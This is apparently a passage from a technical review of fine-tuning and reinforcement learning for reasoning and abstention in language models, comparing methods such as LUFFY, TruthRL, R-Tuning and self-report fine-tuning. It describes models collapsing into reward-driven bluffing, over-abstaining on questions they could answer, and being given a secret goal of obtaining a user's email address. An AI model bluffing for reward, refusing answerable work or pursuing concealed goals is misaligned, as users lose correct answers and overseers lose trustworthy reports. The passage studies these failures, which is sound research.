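Lowering the weight on expert demonstrations during training doesn't stop a model from copying their superficial features. In the simpler version of CHORD, the model adopted the expert's wordy style and lost its own concise one. Zhang and colleagues therefore multiply each expert token's loss by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the token. The gradient on the token's logit then has magnitude $p(1-p)^2$, which peaks at a probability of one third. In the earlier abstention example, the token that begins the verdict has a probability of 2% and the closing "Unknown" has 90%. Their gradients have magnitudes of 0.019 and 0.009, so the verdict token's is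 about twice as large. In LUFFY's shaped version, it is about 15 times as large.

### LUFFY's results in 2025

*Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* tested LUFFY on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and reported that it beat earlier reinforcement-learning methods by an average of 6.4 points across six mathematics benchmarks. The paper also reported a 6.2-point lead on three tests of science and general knowledge, which were out of distribution because the training data contained only mathematics.

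However, the earlier methods had used different training data. Compared with reinforcement learning on the same questions without demonstrations, LUFFY scored 4.6 points higher in mathematics (50.1 against 45.5) but only 0.5 points higher on the other tests (57.8 against 57.3), so the demonstrations added very little outside mathematics.

The other tests also measure more than knowledge. They are multiple-choice, so random guessing would score about 25%, but before training the model scored only 18.2% on ARC-Challenge and 11.1% on GPQA-Diamond. Some of any later gain must therefore come from learning to answer in a form the grader accepts.

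With the same demonstrations as LUFFY, SFT followed by reinforcement learning scored 48.2 in mathematics and 44.8 on the other tests, where it was 13 points below LUFFY. *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* attributed the weakness outside mathematics to "superficial and rigid imitation" during SFT. If that were right, it would be a good reason to prefer mixed training for honesty too.

### Two bugs in the SFT baselines

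Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, traced much of SFT's weakness to software bugs. The larger bug was in DeepSpeed, a library for training large models. To save memory, such libraries split a batch into micro-batches, add up their gradients and then update the model. When DeepSpeed kept the optimizer's data in ordinary memory instead of on the graphics chips, it passed only the first micro-batch's gradient to the optimizer. LUFFY's SFT baseline ran on OpenRLHF, a framework that used DeepSpeed in this way. LUFFY itself ran on verl, which doesn't use DeepSpeed, so the bug lowered only the baseline's scores.

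The smaller bug was in how OpenRLHF averaged the loss. It took the mean within each mini-batch and then the mean of those means. If one mini-batch has 1,000 answer tokens and another has 4,000, each token in the first counts four times as much. This mattered little for long mathematical solutions, but it could matter more in abstention training, where a mini-batch of short refusals would get the same weight as one full of worked answers.

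With both bugs, SFT averaged 48.3 on five mathematics tests and MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge test. Fixing the optimizer raised the average to 53.4, and fixing both bugs raised it to 54.0, close to the 53.8 from a separate implementation in verl. SRFT's baseline had a different problem, a learning rate one-tenth of that used in the other studies. When Limozin and colleagues replaced the baseline's settings with LUFFY's, SRFT's lead over SFT shrank from 7.6 points to 2.1.

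The next table gives average accuracy in percent for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on LUFFY's two groups of tests.

| Training | Six mathematics tests | Three other tests |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, corrected | 52.2 | 52.4 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning, corrected | 57.0 | 59.9 |
| LUFFY, as published | 50.1 | 57.8 |
| LUFFY, rerun | 46.3 | 58.0 |
| ReLIFT, rerun | 48.8 | 56.2 |
| Prefix-RFT, as published | 51.8 | 58.4 |
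| HPT, as published | 52.7 | 59.0 |
| SRFT, as published | 53.2 | 62.5 |

In mathematics, SFT followed by reinforcement learning beats the best mixed method by 3.8 points. Limozin and colleagues averaged their own baselines over three runs with different random seeds but reran LUFFY and ReLIFT only once each. LUFFY's rerun scored 3.8 points below its published result, but corrected SFT alone beats even the published result, so the conclusion doesn't depend on whether the rerun was fair.

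The claim about superficial imitation now looks much weaker. On the three other tests, SFT followed by reinforcement learning scored 44.8 in LUFFY's comparison and 59.9 in the corrected one. But SFT alone scored only 24.6% on GPQA-Diamond, about what guessing would get, and reinforcement learning on mathematics raised this to 40.6%.

SRFT still leads on the other tests, by 62.5 to 59.9. Nearly three quarters of that lead comes from GPQA-Diamond, where its 5.8-point advantage is only 11 or 12 of 198 questions and may be due to chance. However, a longer LUFFY run in the original paper reached 61.8 on these tests. Mixed training may carry over slightly better to other subjects, but nobody has yet run enough seeds to tell.

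The gap was much larger with Llama-3.1-8B, which has had less training in mathematics. On five mathematics tests, SFT followed by reinforcement learning averaged 43.7, SFT alone 33.9, and HPT, the best mixed method, 21.5. The figures for HPT, SRFT and Prefix-RFT come from their own papers, which used a simpler prompt. After SFT, Llama began reinforcement learning with about 60% of its answers right, whereas it never passed 30% under LUFFY or ReLIFT.

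These comparisons change the amount of imitation as well as the order. LUFFY trains for 500 steps of 128 questions each, so the model sees 64,000 demonstrations, counting repeats. In three passes through the SFT data it sees about 138,000, without seven failed rollouts beside each one. The results therefore show that the older recipe, SFT followed by reinforcement learning, uses computation more efficiently, but not that mixing is harmful in itself. SFT takes little computation, and with only 50 steps of reinforcement learning afterwards, the older recipe still averaged 55.6 in mathematics using a little over half of LUFFY's computation.

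### Mixing after thorough SFT

Limozin and colleagues leave open whether mixed training would help a model that has already had proper SFT. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) had tested this with Qwen2.5-7B in *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning*. When training started from a model that had gained all it could from SFT, ordinary reinforcement learning did best, and the mixed method SRFT did not stabilize.

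Their SFT used up to 889,000 demonstrations and reached 76.9, and reinforcement learning then raised this to 78.1. By extrapolating the learning curves, they estimated that LUFFY would level off at 72.7 however long it ran, and reinforcement learning alone at 74.3. (These scores are higher than Limozin and colleagues' partly because 61% of the problems are school-level ones from a test called GSM8K.)

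LUFFY had only 37,000 demonstrations, but that can't fully explain its lower scores. Ding and colleagues report that the mixed methods did worse with the full set in preliminary tests. Stronger evidence is that SFT on just 1,000 demonstrations reached 74.1, above LUFFY's estimated ceiling. SFT on the same 1,000 brought Llama-3.2-3B to 24.2, compared with 8.5 for LUFFY and 12.2 for HPT. Those demonstrations came from a set chosen for quality, which may account for some of the difference.

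Results for mixed methods also depend heavily on the starting model. Qwen2.5-Math-7B learned faster with HPT than with the other reinforcement-learning methods, but the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B did worse with HPT than with plain GRPO.

SFT can also go on too long. Ding and colleagues got the best final results by switching to reinforcement learning once the loss on held-out demonstrations had levelled off, and found that severe overfitting left little room for reinforcement learning to improve the model. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) found the same with a 4-billion-parameter model. After reinforcement learning, the model averaged 17.5 on mathematics tests when the SFT had been excessive and 20.0 when it had been moderate. The overtrained model gave its likeliest outputs too much probability to explore alternatives.

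### Learning from an opening

PrefixRL, the method in *Reuse your FLOPs*, offers the best evidence in this group that a model can learn something other than the text it is given. The paper took 1,000 problems that a version of Llama-3.1-8B had failed 512 times each, and sampled from the model until it had one correct solution to each. It cut each solution at three random points between 40% and 80% of the way through. The model then practised completing these openings as well as solving the original problems. The update excluded the openings' tokens, so the model was not directly trained to write them.

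In a separate experiment, the model practised only on problems with openings, and its accuracy on the same problems without them also rose. It improved first on problems with openings of about the length it had practised with, then on those with shorter openings, and finally on those with none. When all the practice openings were very long, accuracy without openings still rose, but took more training steps to do so.

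During training, the model came to use strategies other than the one in the opening. For one problem, more than half of the openings mentioned the Erdős–Gallai theorem, and at first nearly 90% of the model's continuations used it. That share fell steadily during training, while Dirichlet's theorem, which had appeared in fewer than 2%, became more common. The same change occurred when the model solved the problem without an opening. This analysis covers two problems and identifies strategies by keywords, so it shows that a model can drop a demonstrated strategy but doesn't establish how often this happens.

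Transfer also depended on whether the problem in the prompt was related to the one being practised. When the model practised one problem with a related problem and its solution in the prompt, it solved the practised problem within four attempts 63% of the time and the related one 60% of the time. With ordinary reinforcement learning on the first problem alone, its success rate on that problem reached 18%, with little transfer. An unrelated problem in the prompt gave no such benefit. By analogy, an opening that works through a menu price by price might teach a model to do this unprompted and to notice when no further price follows, but nobody has tried it.

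PrefixRL beat SFT followed by reinforcement learning by 12 points on a 2025 competition test. This seems to contradict Limozin and colleagues, but they used 46,000 solutions from a stronger model for SFT, while the PrefixRL comparison used 1,000 of the model's own. SFT on that small set sharply reduced the variety of the model's answers. When there are few demonstrations, using their openings in reinforcement learning may work better than SFT on them.

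There is also a proof that adding openings doesn't change which policy is best. Like the length-free bound for imitation, the proof assumes that some policy available to the model could produce all the demonstrations. This assumption is reasonable when the demonstrations are solutions sampled from the model itself.

### A search agent with four demonstrations

A few complete demonstrations can also start a behaviour that reward then develops. Han, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Can David Beat Goliath?*, trained small models to answer questions that require several documents, with the model either searching or answering at each turn. With few rollouts per question, small models tend to stop searching and answer from memory, because hardly any of their searches lead to a reward. This resembles the collapse into "Unknown" on the price puzzles.

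For the first 50 training steps, every group contained the model's own trajectories and one of four expert trajectories. The next 215 steps used no expert trajectories. As in ANCHOR, the importance ratio was calculated as if the old policy had written the expert's text. Qwen2.5-1.5B then answered 22.6% of questions exactly right across six test sets, compared with 11.9% for the best alternative on the same budget. It made 3.13 searches per question, and the alternative made 0.45.

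Four trajectories can't contain the facts needed to answer thousands of questions, so the model must have learned mainly the procedure of searching, reading and searching again from them. On questions about events after its original training data, which it couldn't answer from memory, it scored 36.9%, compared with 16.7%.

Han and colleagues added more than demonstrations. Half of their reward depended on the share of the necessary documents that the model found, and training also resumed promising searches that had stopped short. The best alternative rewarded retrieval too, so such a reward isn't enough by itself, but the two rewards differed in detail. With Llama-3.2-1B, their method beat the best alternative by only 0.8 points. The collection contained evidence for every training question, so the model never had to learn when to give up.

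### Whether the bugs affect ANCHOR

On the price puzzles, mixing beat SFT followed by GRPO, the reverse of the corrected result in mathematics. It is unclear whether ANCHOR's SFT baseline ran on affected software. Liu and colleagues cite verl and none of the frameworks with the optimizer bug, but this is only weak evidence that the baseline avoided that bug, because LUFFY also used verl for reinforcement learning but ran its SFT on OpenRLHF. Even if the baseline ran on verl, it could have been affected by the loss-averaging bug, which verl had until November 2025, the month of the ANCHOR paper.

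The bugs are unlikely to explain the whole result. Together they lowered SFT's mathematics score by 5.7 points, while ANCHOR with its strongest model scored 76 points higher on answerable puzzles than SFT followed by GRPO. Lost gradients might do more harm to a small model on an unfamiliar task, but probably not enough to account for that gap.

More likely, the models hadn't learned the task from SFT before GRPO began. In mathematics, over 80% of Qwen's training answers were already correct when reinforcement learning started. After SFT on the price puzzles, the models could solve at most a third of the answerable ones. Researchers could test this explanation by generating a hundred times as many puzzles and repeating the comparison. If SFT followed by GRPO then matched ANCHOR, ANCHOR's advantage would be that it needs fewer demonstrations, and its mixing would have no special connection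 with honesty.

### What accuracy leaves out

Suppose two models each solve 57% of a set of problems. One replies "I don't know" to the rest, and the other makes up answers. A mathematics benchmark gives both 57%, but the ternary reward would give the first an average of 0.57 and the second 0.14. Training on right-or-wrong rewards favours the second model, because a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 on average and an abstention earns nothing.

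A model can rarely solve a competition problem without using the numbers in it, so higher accuracy on new problems suggests that it has become better at using the information in the prompt. But it might still answer if one of those numbers were missing. GPT-4o solved most of the longest complete price puzzles but failed to recognise most of the incomplete ones as incomplete.

*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) proves, for a simplified model, that SFT generalises to new problems if the methods those problems need appear often enough in the demonstrations. This helps explain why large sets of demonstrations work so well in mathematics. But the theory has a similar gap, because demonstrating the right method doesn't stop a model from learning a shortcut such as counting statements.

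The best training order may also differ when the relevant evidence is inside the model. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) trained models to predict their own behaviour, which is closer to knowing what one knows than solving equations is. On the full set of tasks, Llama scored below the untrained model after every recipe that included SFT, even when reinforcement learning followed, and above it after every recipe that used reinforcement learning alone. The study's explanation is that SFT tied the model to the format of its training examples, so it couldn't produce the varied formats the other tasks required.

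## Abstention trained by reward alone or by examples alone

Studies that train abstention with only demonstrations or only rewards help show what each contributes when the two are combined. Demonstrations can get a model to start saying "I don't know" and, on puzzles, can teach it to check whether an answer exists. A reward can make abstention depend on how often the model's own answers are right. But either method can produce a model that abstains on almost everything, and some models make more correct abstentions mainly because they answer fewer questions.

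### Labels from the model's own mistakes

R-Tuning, a supervised method from 2024, tests the model on the training questions before training it. It keeps the correct answer for questions the model gets right and replaces it with "I don't know" for those it gets wrong. The model is then trained on the relabelled questions with ordinary SFT. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, relabelled the questions that the base model got wrong. Wei and colleagues used a stricter cut-off, relabelling a question only if all 256 of the model's answers were wrong.

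These labels mark the model's own gaps, unlike an "I don't know" copied from another model, so the model can learn to predict them from any internal sign that a fact is unfamiliar. But SFT doesn't force it to use such a sign. If it failed mostly on questions about minor films, it could also fit the examples fairly well by abstaining on all questions about minor films.

Wei and colleagues compared R-Tuning with their own method, TruthRL, which uses GRPO with the ternary reward. The table gives average percentages for Llama-3.1-8B on four sets of factual questions, which the model answered from memory.

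| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstains | Right when it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 | 37.7 |
| SFT on correct answers | 24.8 | 75.2 | 0.0 | 24.8 |
| R-Tuning | 19.9 | 33.5 | 46.6 | 37.3 |
| GRPO, binary reward | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0.0 | 36.7 |
| TruthRL | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 | 60.2 |

SFT alone made the model's answers much worse, and R-Tuning made up for that, leaving the model right on about 37% of the questions it answers, the same as before any fine-tuning. R-Tuning lost 4.9 points of right answers compared with plain SFT, whereas abstaining at random on 46.6% of the questions would have lost 11.6. Its abstentions therefore depended on something related to the model's knowledge. TruthRL lost 5.7 points compared with the binary reward, whereas random abstention would have lost 17.8. These comparisons are rough, since each row is a separately trained model.

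R-Tuning's success also depends on the starting model. Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *TIAR* that, on AbstentionBench, R-Tuning did well with Qwen3-8B, getting the best abstention scores on two of the test sets, but did poorly with Llama-3.1-8B.

The clearest sign of imitated abstention comes from Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*. They trained models on open factual questions and then gave them multiple-choice science questions. The untrained Llama answered 81.7% of these correctly, but after R-Tuning it abstained on 87.8%. It therefore declined at least 69.5% of the questions despite having answered them correctly before, so its abstentions didn't follow its knowledge. Llama trained with the ternary reward instead abstained on 18.1%. The R-Tuned model may have learned a general inclination to abstain, or the unfamiliar format may have triggered the abstentions.

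### What the ternary reward adds

TruthRL needs no labels for what the model knows, because the rollouts provide that information. A group of rollouts containing only abstentions and wrong answers favours abstention, whereas Wei and colleagues say that a group with abstentions and at least one right answer penalises it. During training, the share of abstentions rose in the groups without a right answer and fell in those with one.

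However, their description of the penalty is too simple. An abstention earns 0, which is above the group's mean reward whenever wrong answers outnumber right ones. A group with one right answer, five wrong ones and two abstentions therefore still favours abstention. Because the reward compares abstaining with a typical attempt, it doesn't protect knowledge the model can retrieve only occasionally.

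The reward did more than make the models cautious. When Llama could read retrieved documents on the CRAG benchmark, TruthRL cut its wrong answers from 43.5% to 19.4% of questions and raised its right answers from 48.8% to 56.6%. A score that combines these two rates can't show whether the model got better at choosing when to abstain or just got better at answering.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, separate these effects. Let $c$ be the share of questions a model answers and $r_0$ the starting model's error rate when it answers everything. The trained model's error rate on the questions it answers is then

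$$r(c)=\frac{r_0}{c}-G_{\text{ans}}-\frac{1-c}{c}\,G_{\text{dis}}.$$

$G_{\text{ans}}$ is the net number of wrong answers that training turned into right ones, divided by the number of questions answered. $G_{\text{dis}}$ is the share of declined questions that the starting model would have got wrong. Suppose the starting model gets 50 of 100 questions wrong, and the trained model declines 50 questions, including 40 of those the starting model got wrong. If training changes no answers, 10 errors remain among the 50 answers, and the formula gives 1 − 0 − 0.8, or 20%.

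One study compared TruthRL with the starting model plus an external rule that withholds its least confident answers, set so that both answered the same number of questions. Across three models and three sets of factual questions, 84.3% of the questions TruthRL declined were ones the starting model got wrong. For the questions the rule declined, the figure was 84.6% when the rule used semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning varies across repeated answers, and 59.5% when it used a cruder measure, the average probability of the answer's tokens. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from better answers, which lowered its error rate by about 5 points.

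The trained model therefore chose which questions to decline about as well as a good measure of uncertainty applied to the untrained model. TruthRL plausibly trained the model to say "I don't know" based on uncertainty it already had. That would make its abstention on recall questions grounded, though similar success rates don't prove that the trained model uses the same signal.

R-Tuning did worse under the same test. Its models were wrong on 29.0% of the questions they answered, while the same models before R-Tuning were wrong on 23.6% when the semantic-entropy rule was used to withhold uncertain answers. Zhang and colleagues also trained models for accuracy alone, then withheld uncertain answers using a classifier based on the model's internal activity. That method beat TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons.

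### How abstention can take over

A fixed ternary reward can teach a model to abstain before it has learned to answer. Gao and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with this reward on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. With batches of 64 questions, the model soon abstained on every question and stopped learning, much as plain GRPO got stuck on ANCHOR's price puzzles.

They traced the problem to the mix of groups early in training. Most of the groups that provided any training signal about abstention contained only wrong answers and abstentions. Such groups always push the model towards abstaining, and their combined effect spread to questions it could have learned to answer.

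The size of the reward for abstaining may matter little here. Zhang and colleagues retrained TruthRL with abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and +0.5. In theory, a model should answer when its chance of being right exceeds 25%, 50% and 75% respectively. Yet in eight of the nine combinations of model and test set, the share of questions answered varied by less than 5 percentage points.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation could explain this. If a group has six wrong answers and two abstentions, each abstention has an advantage of +1.73 at all three settings, because the division cancels the size of the difference in reward. The same happens in a group of right answers and abstentions. The abstention reward affects the advantages only when a group contains right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

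Such groups should be more common on multiple-choice questions, where even a guess is sometimes right, and there the abstention reward did matter. Jha and colleagues trained Granite-3.3-2B, a small IBM model, on questions from medical entrance exams. It abstained on 7% of them with an abstention reward of −0.25, on 78% with a reward of 0 and on all of them with 0.3. The first two rewards favour answering when the chance of being right exceeds 37.5% and 50%, respectively, and the model's average accuracy was about 47%. It switched from mostly answering to mostly abstaining as the required chance passed that average, as a model would if it could barely tell its right answers from its wrong ones. It could tell them apart to some extent, because about 71% of the answers it still gave at a reward of 0 were right.

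Gao and colleagues make the reward for abstaining depend on the group of rollouts. Abstaining earns −1 if any rollout in the group is right and +1 if none is. In an initial stage, half the questions instead use a reward that gives abstentions and errors nothing, so groups without a right answer have no effect on those questions. On Natural Questions, Llama's right answers rose from 34.9% under the fixed reward to 42.7%, and its wrong answers rose from 11.5% to 16.7%.

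Using the right-or-wrong reward for all questions in that first stage eliminated abstention, and the second stage couldn't restore it because no rollout abstained. Inserting an "I don't know" should help in such a case.

### A supervised warm-up

Jha and colleagues tested the closest sequential counterpart to mixing, training the model first on demonstrations of abstention and then with a ternary reward. In one version, they replaced the correct answers to a random 30% of the training questions with "I don't know", which is close to the earlier example of a demonstrator who abstains on 30% of questions regardless of what the learner knows. In another, they used R-Tuning labels.

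The warm-up was most useful on competition mathematics, where Granite almost never abstained by itself. The table gives its results in percent.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, but free to abstain | 46.0 | 54.0 | 0.0 |
| Reward only | 66.0 | 34.0 | 0.0 |
| Random labels, then reward | 35.0 | 26.0 | 39.0 |
| R-Tuning labels, then reward | 21.3 | 33.7 | 44.4 |

The warm-up got the model to abstain, but there is no sign that it abstained on the right questions. If the reward-only model had declined a random 39% of the questions, it would have got about 40% right and 21% wrong, both better than the results for the model with random labels. The difference is small and may not mean much, because the test set had only about 100 questions and the reward for abstaining was −0.25 without the warm-up and −0.5 with it. Still, abstaining on the right questions should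 have clearly beaten abstaining at random.

The R-Tuning labels did worse than random ones here, even though they carried information about the model's knowledge. Jha and colleagues attribute this to how many of them there were. After fine-tuning, about 60% of the model's replies were "I don't know", and reinforcement learning couldn't correct this. On the medical questions, by contrast, the model with the R-Tuning warm-up got 47% right and abstained on 8%, almost the same as with the reward alone. The frequency of abstentions in the demonstrations may therefore matter as much as whether they occur on the right questions.

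### Questions about dates

When the evidence is in the prompt, demonstrations can also show a model how to check it. In *When Silence Is Golden*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained models to read a passage and answer questions such as who was married to the actress Anna Karina from 1966 to 1967. She had divorced in 1965, so the right reply is "No Answer".

Qwen2.5-1.5B was first fine-tuned on one to two thousand worked solutions by OpenAI's o1, all of which reached the right answer, and then trained with GRPO. The reinforcement learning failed without the worked solutions. After both steps, the model gave exactly the right answer to 43.4% of the easier questions and 35.8% of the harder ones, more than GPT-4o. Ordinary SFT on the answers reached only 1.8% and 4.0%.

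Compared with SFT, reinforcement learning made the model recognise more of the unanswerable questions in the easier set but fewer in the harder one. When 12.4% of the training questions were unanswerable, the model rarely abstained, but when Zhou and colleagues raised the share to 50%, it abstained on every question.

The reward can account for both outcomes. A right answer received up to 2 points, a correct "No Answer" received 1, and any other reply received nothing apart from a format bonus. Suppose a model can't tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones, and ignore partial credit for similar wording. When 12.4% of the questions are unanswerable, the model gets more reward by always answering than by always abstaining if it gets more than about 7% of the answerable questions right. When 50% are unanswerable, it has to get more than half of the answerable ones right. A model can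 therefore switch from always answering to always abstaining in response to the reward, without checking the passage for missing evidence.

The models' training also transferred poorly to SQuAD 2.0, another reading test, where they faced 1,531 unanswerable questions. Before training, Qwen2.5-1.5B declined 1,266 of these, but also 1,047 answerable ones. After SFT on the easier date questions, it declined 1,052 unanswerable and 665 answerable questions. After the worked solutions and reinforcement learning, it declined only 11 and 4. Reinforcement learning had improved its answers about dates but almost eliminated its abstention on SQuAD 2.0, so at least the abstention it learned was specific to the training task.

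### Logic twins and the price of a bluff

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied when a reward keeps a model honest. Their puzzles avoid the counting cue in ANCHOR's price data and are written in Datalog, a language of facts and if-then rules. In a small example, p1 and p2 are facts, p3 follows from p1 and p2 together, p4 follows from p3, and p5 follows from p6. The question is whether p4 can be derived, and it can. In the unanswerable version, p4 follows from p6 instead, and nothing establishes p6. Both versions have the same facts, the same number of rules and the same length.

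The model replies DERIVABLE with a proof, or UNDERIVABLE with a closure, a list of everything that follows from the facts and rules. A program checks the proof or closure, and the reward is as follows.

| Reply | Reward |
|---|---|
| DERIVABLE, valid proof | 1 |
| DERIVABLE, no valid proof | $b$ |
| UNDERIVABLE, valid closure | $r$ |
| UNDERIVABLE, invalid closure | 0 |

The reward $b$ for an unproved claim is meant to imitate tasks in which one verdict can't be checked, such as the claim that a program has no bugs. On an underivable puzzle, replying DERIVABLE is a bluff that always earns $b$. An honest attempt earns $r$ only if the closure is valid, which happens with probability $p$, so its average reward is $pr$.

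Suppose $k$ of the $n$ rollouts in a group bluff and the rest make honest attempts. The group's mean reward is then $\big(kb+(n-k)pr\big)/n$ on average, and the expected advantage of a bluff is

$$b-\frac{kb+(n-k)pr}{n}=\frac{n-k}{n}\,(b-pr).$$

In every mixed group, the update favours honesty if $pr/b>1$ and bluffing if $pr/b<1$. This version of GRPO subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation; dividing by it would move the threshold.

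For the main model, a Qwen2.5-3B whose closures were valid 77% of the time, $b$ was 0.6, so $r$ had to exceed about 0.78 to avoid collapse. With $r$ at 0.62, honest verdicts on underivable puzzles fell to 0% within 60 steps. With $r$ at 0.83, they were at 94% and 96% after 100 steps in two runs. Across seven conditions, covering Datalog, Python code and school mathematics, no run with $pr/b$ above 1 collapsed. Most of the measured limits come from a single run each.

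Runs just above the threshold first became less honest. The full condition is $\tilde p\,r/b>1+\kappa$, where $\tilde p$ is the success rate weighted towards puzzles on which the model still gives both verdicts, and $\kappa$ measures the pull from derivable puzzles, where DERIVABLE is the right reply. Before reinforcement learning, an update on one kind of puzzle moved the verdict on the other kind by almost as much. The pull faded once the model's verdicts on derivable puzzles had settled. Early in training, a reward can therefore shift a model's general inclination even when the model can tell the cases apart.

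The successful models did distinguish derivable puzzles from their underivable twins. In all the Datalog runs that rewarded bluffs, the models still answered DERIVABLE on at least 97.5% of new derivable puzzles, so those that kept answering UNDERIVABLE on the twins weren't giving every puzzle the same verdict. They also couldn't have relied on the number of rules or the length of the puzzle.

The reward didn't teach the Datalog and code models this distinction, however. Bottman and Oblomkov had already fine-tuned them on demonstrations, and the main model gave honest verdicts on 99% of underivable puzzles before reinforcement learning began. Supervised fine-tuning on twins had taught it to recognise a broken chain, and the reward determined whether it kept reporting one.

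### A checker and a lottery

Bottman and Oblomkov tested whether checking matters beyond the size of the reward by comparing the checker with a lottery. The lottery gave an honest verdict a reward of $r$ at random, with a probability equal to the model's starting success rate. Both methods gave the same average reward at first, but under the lottery a better closure earned no extra reward.

When $pr/b$ started at 0.95, just below the threshold of 1, honesty fell in all four runs with the checker and then recovered to between 68% and 85%. In all four lottery runs, it fell to 1% or less. Under the checker, the success rate rose from 77% to about 86%, which raised $pr/b$ above 1 while the model was still making honest attempts. The paper calls this a race because the success rate has to rise before the honest attempts disappear and leave nothing to improve.

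With $pr/b$ at 3, above the threshold, both the lottery and the checker runs ended with 100% honest verdicts, but only the checker improved the closures. So rewarding the right verdict can be enough to preserve it, while improving the reasoning requires a reward that depends on the reasoning. Most abstention rewards depend only on the final "I don't know", so in this respect they are more like the lottery.

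Nobody has tested this, but inserting a demonstration might change whether the model learns to be honest or to bluff. Every group on an underivable puzzle would contain a valid closure, so honest attempts couldn't disappear from the updates. The demonstration would have a positive advantage over bluffs as long as $r$ exceeded $b$.

Bottman and Oblomkov instead varied the reward over time. They trained the main model for 100 steps with $pr/b$ at 3, then cut it to 0.95. The model stayed at least 89% honest over the next 100 steps, whereas the four models trained at 0.95 from the start all fell below 50% at some point.

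### When "I don't know" is the bluff

In the mathematics condition, the roles of answering and abstaining are reversed. Every problem has an answer, and Qwen2.5-1.5B, which had no prior fine-tuning on demonstrations, was right on 70.1% of the training problems when it answered. A right answer earned 1, "I don't know" earned 0 and a wrong answer earned $-\lambda$. Adding $\lambda$ to every reward leaves the advantages unchanged and gives abstention a guaranteed reward of $\lambda$. "I don't know" is therefore the bluff, and collapse means giving that response to every problem.

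The threshold is now a penalty of $p/(1-p)$, or about 2.3. The model still answered at a penalty of about 2.9, slightly above the threshold, but it collapsed into abstaining in both runs at a penalty of about 9. A larger penalty for errors doesn't make a model more honest if the model can avoid it by abstaining on problems it usually solves.

Rewarding an honest verdict too heavily can also backfire. In the code condition, models judged Python functions, half of which had a bug. They could reply CORRECT without proof, or BUGGY with an input on which the function fails. According to the calculations, models should start calling correct programs BUGGY too when $pr/b$ exceeds about 2.2. At a ratio of 2, both models still called 78% to 79% of correct programs correct. At 3, they did so for only 45% and 52%, but they identified 93% and 87% of the buggy ones, so someone who looked only at the buggy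 programs would conclude that honesty had improved.

### What remains after a collapse

Bottman and Oblomkov also tested whether the collapsed Datalog models could still recognise a broken chain. Before reinforcement learning, they fitted a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input, to separate derivable from underivable puzzles. They then applied the probe unchanged to ten models that had collapsed into bluffing.

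The activations still separated derivable from underivable puzzles. Given one of each at random, the probe ranked them correctly 92% to 99% of the time. But training had shifted the probe's scores for underivable puzzles towards the derivable side, so with the original cutoff it now called 55% to 98% of them derivable.

This suggests that a collapse can leave much of the underlying distinction intact, so a sharp rise or fall in abstention needn't reflect a change in how well a model recognises missing evidence. But it doesn't prove that the models use the information the probe detects, since a classifier can find a distinction that plays no part in the reply.

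### More abstention or better discrimination

*DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) shows such a shift in models trained to abstain. Its test has 700 answerable and 300 unanswerable questions about the video game Minecraft. The unanswerable ones concern things like copper horse armor, which the game's wiki documented only after the cutoff for the pages the models could search. A model abstains correctly if it says that the information is missing, but not if it denies that copper horse armor exists.

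Qwen2.5-3B abstained correctly on 35.7% of the unanswerable questions. Trust-Align 3B, a version fine-tuned to refuse when documents don't support an answer, did so on 89.3%. But it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions and declined some that other models answered correctly.

Suppose a model abstains whenever its confidence that it has enough evidence falls below a cutoff. Raising the cutoff makes it abstain more on both answerable and unanswerable questions. With better discrimination, its confidence separates the two kinds more clearly, so it can decline more unanswerable questions without declining more answerable ones. If confidence followed a bell curve of the same width for each kind, raising the cutoff alone could increase abstention from 36% to 89% on unanswerable questions and from 7% to 56% on answerable ones. Those final rates are close to Trust-Align's, but the model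 would be no better at telling the two kinds apart.

A model can score high without over-abstaining this much. Gemini 2.5 Flash, without its thinking mode, abstained correctly on 87.7% of the unanswerable questions and still attempted 78.7% of the answerable ones. Gemma 4 31B correctly abstained on 83.3% and attempted 95.7%. Both are general-purpose models, and Gemma is about ten times the size of Trust-Align 3B, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning.

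Thakur and colleagues found that three fine-tuned models all abstained correctly more often than their starting models but attempted fewer answerable questions. Fine-tuning moved them along the existing trade-off between the two without improving it. One of the models, Abstain-R1, was trained partly through reinforcement learning, so the problem isn't confined to training on examples.

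## Experiments that change where the training examples come from

According to imitation theory, a model learns surface habits because of what the demonstrator knows, not because someone else wrote the text. The expert demonstrations used in mixed-policy training usually differ from the model's own answers in both authorship and the knowledge behind them, so it is hard to tell which difference matters. A few recent experiments vary the two separately. When GPT-4.1 was trained to confess wrong answers, errors from outside the model led to more general honesty than the model's own mistakes did. In mathematics, learning from a teacher that had read the solution made models express less doubt and often made them less accurate.

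### Confessing someone else's mistakes

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) introduced self-report fine-tuning, which trains a model to give some false answers and then admit them. They used 385 school-level questions, each in two short dialogues. In one dialogue, GPT-4.1 learns to answer correctly and to confirm the answer when the user asks if it was true. In the other, it learns to give a wrong answer and then admit that it was false.

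They then gave the model secret goals, such as getting a user's email address during a tutoring session, and told it to keep them confidential. When asked directly, the trained model almost always admitted to having a secret goal, while the original model never did. When it had no secret goal, the trained model claimed to have one in at most 1% of cases, so its confessions depended on whether it actually had one.

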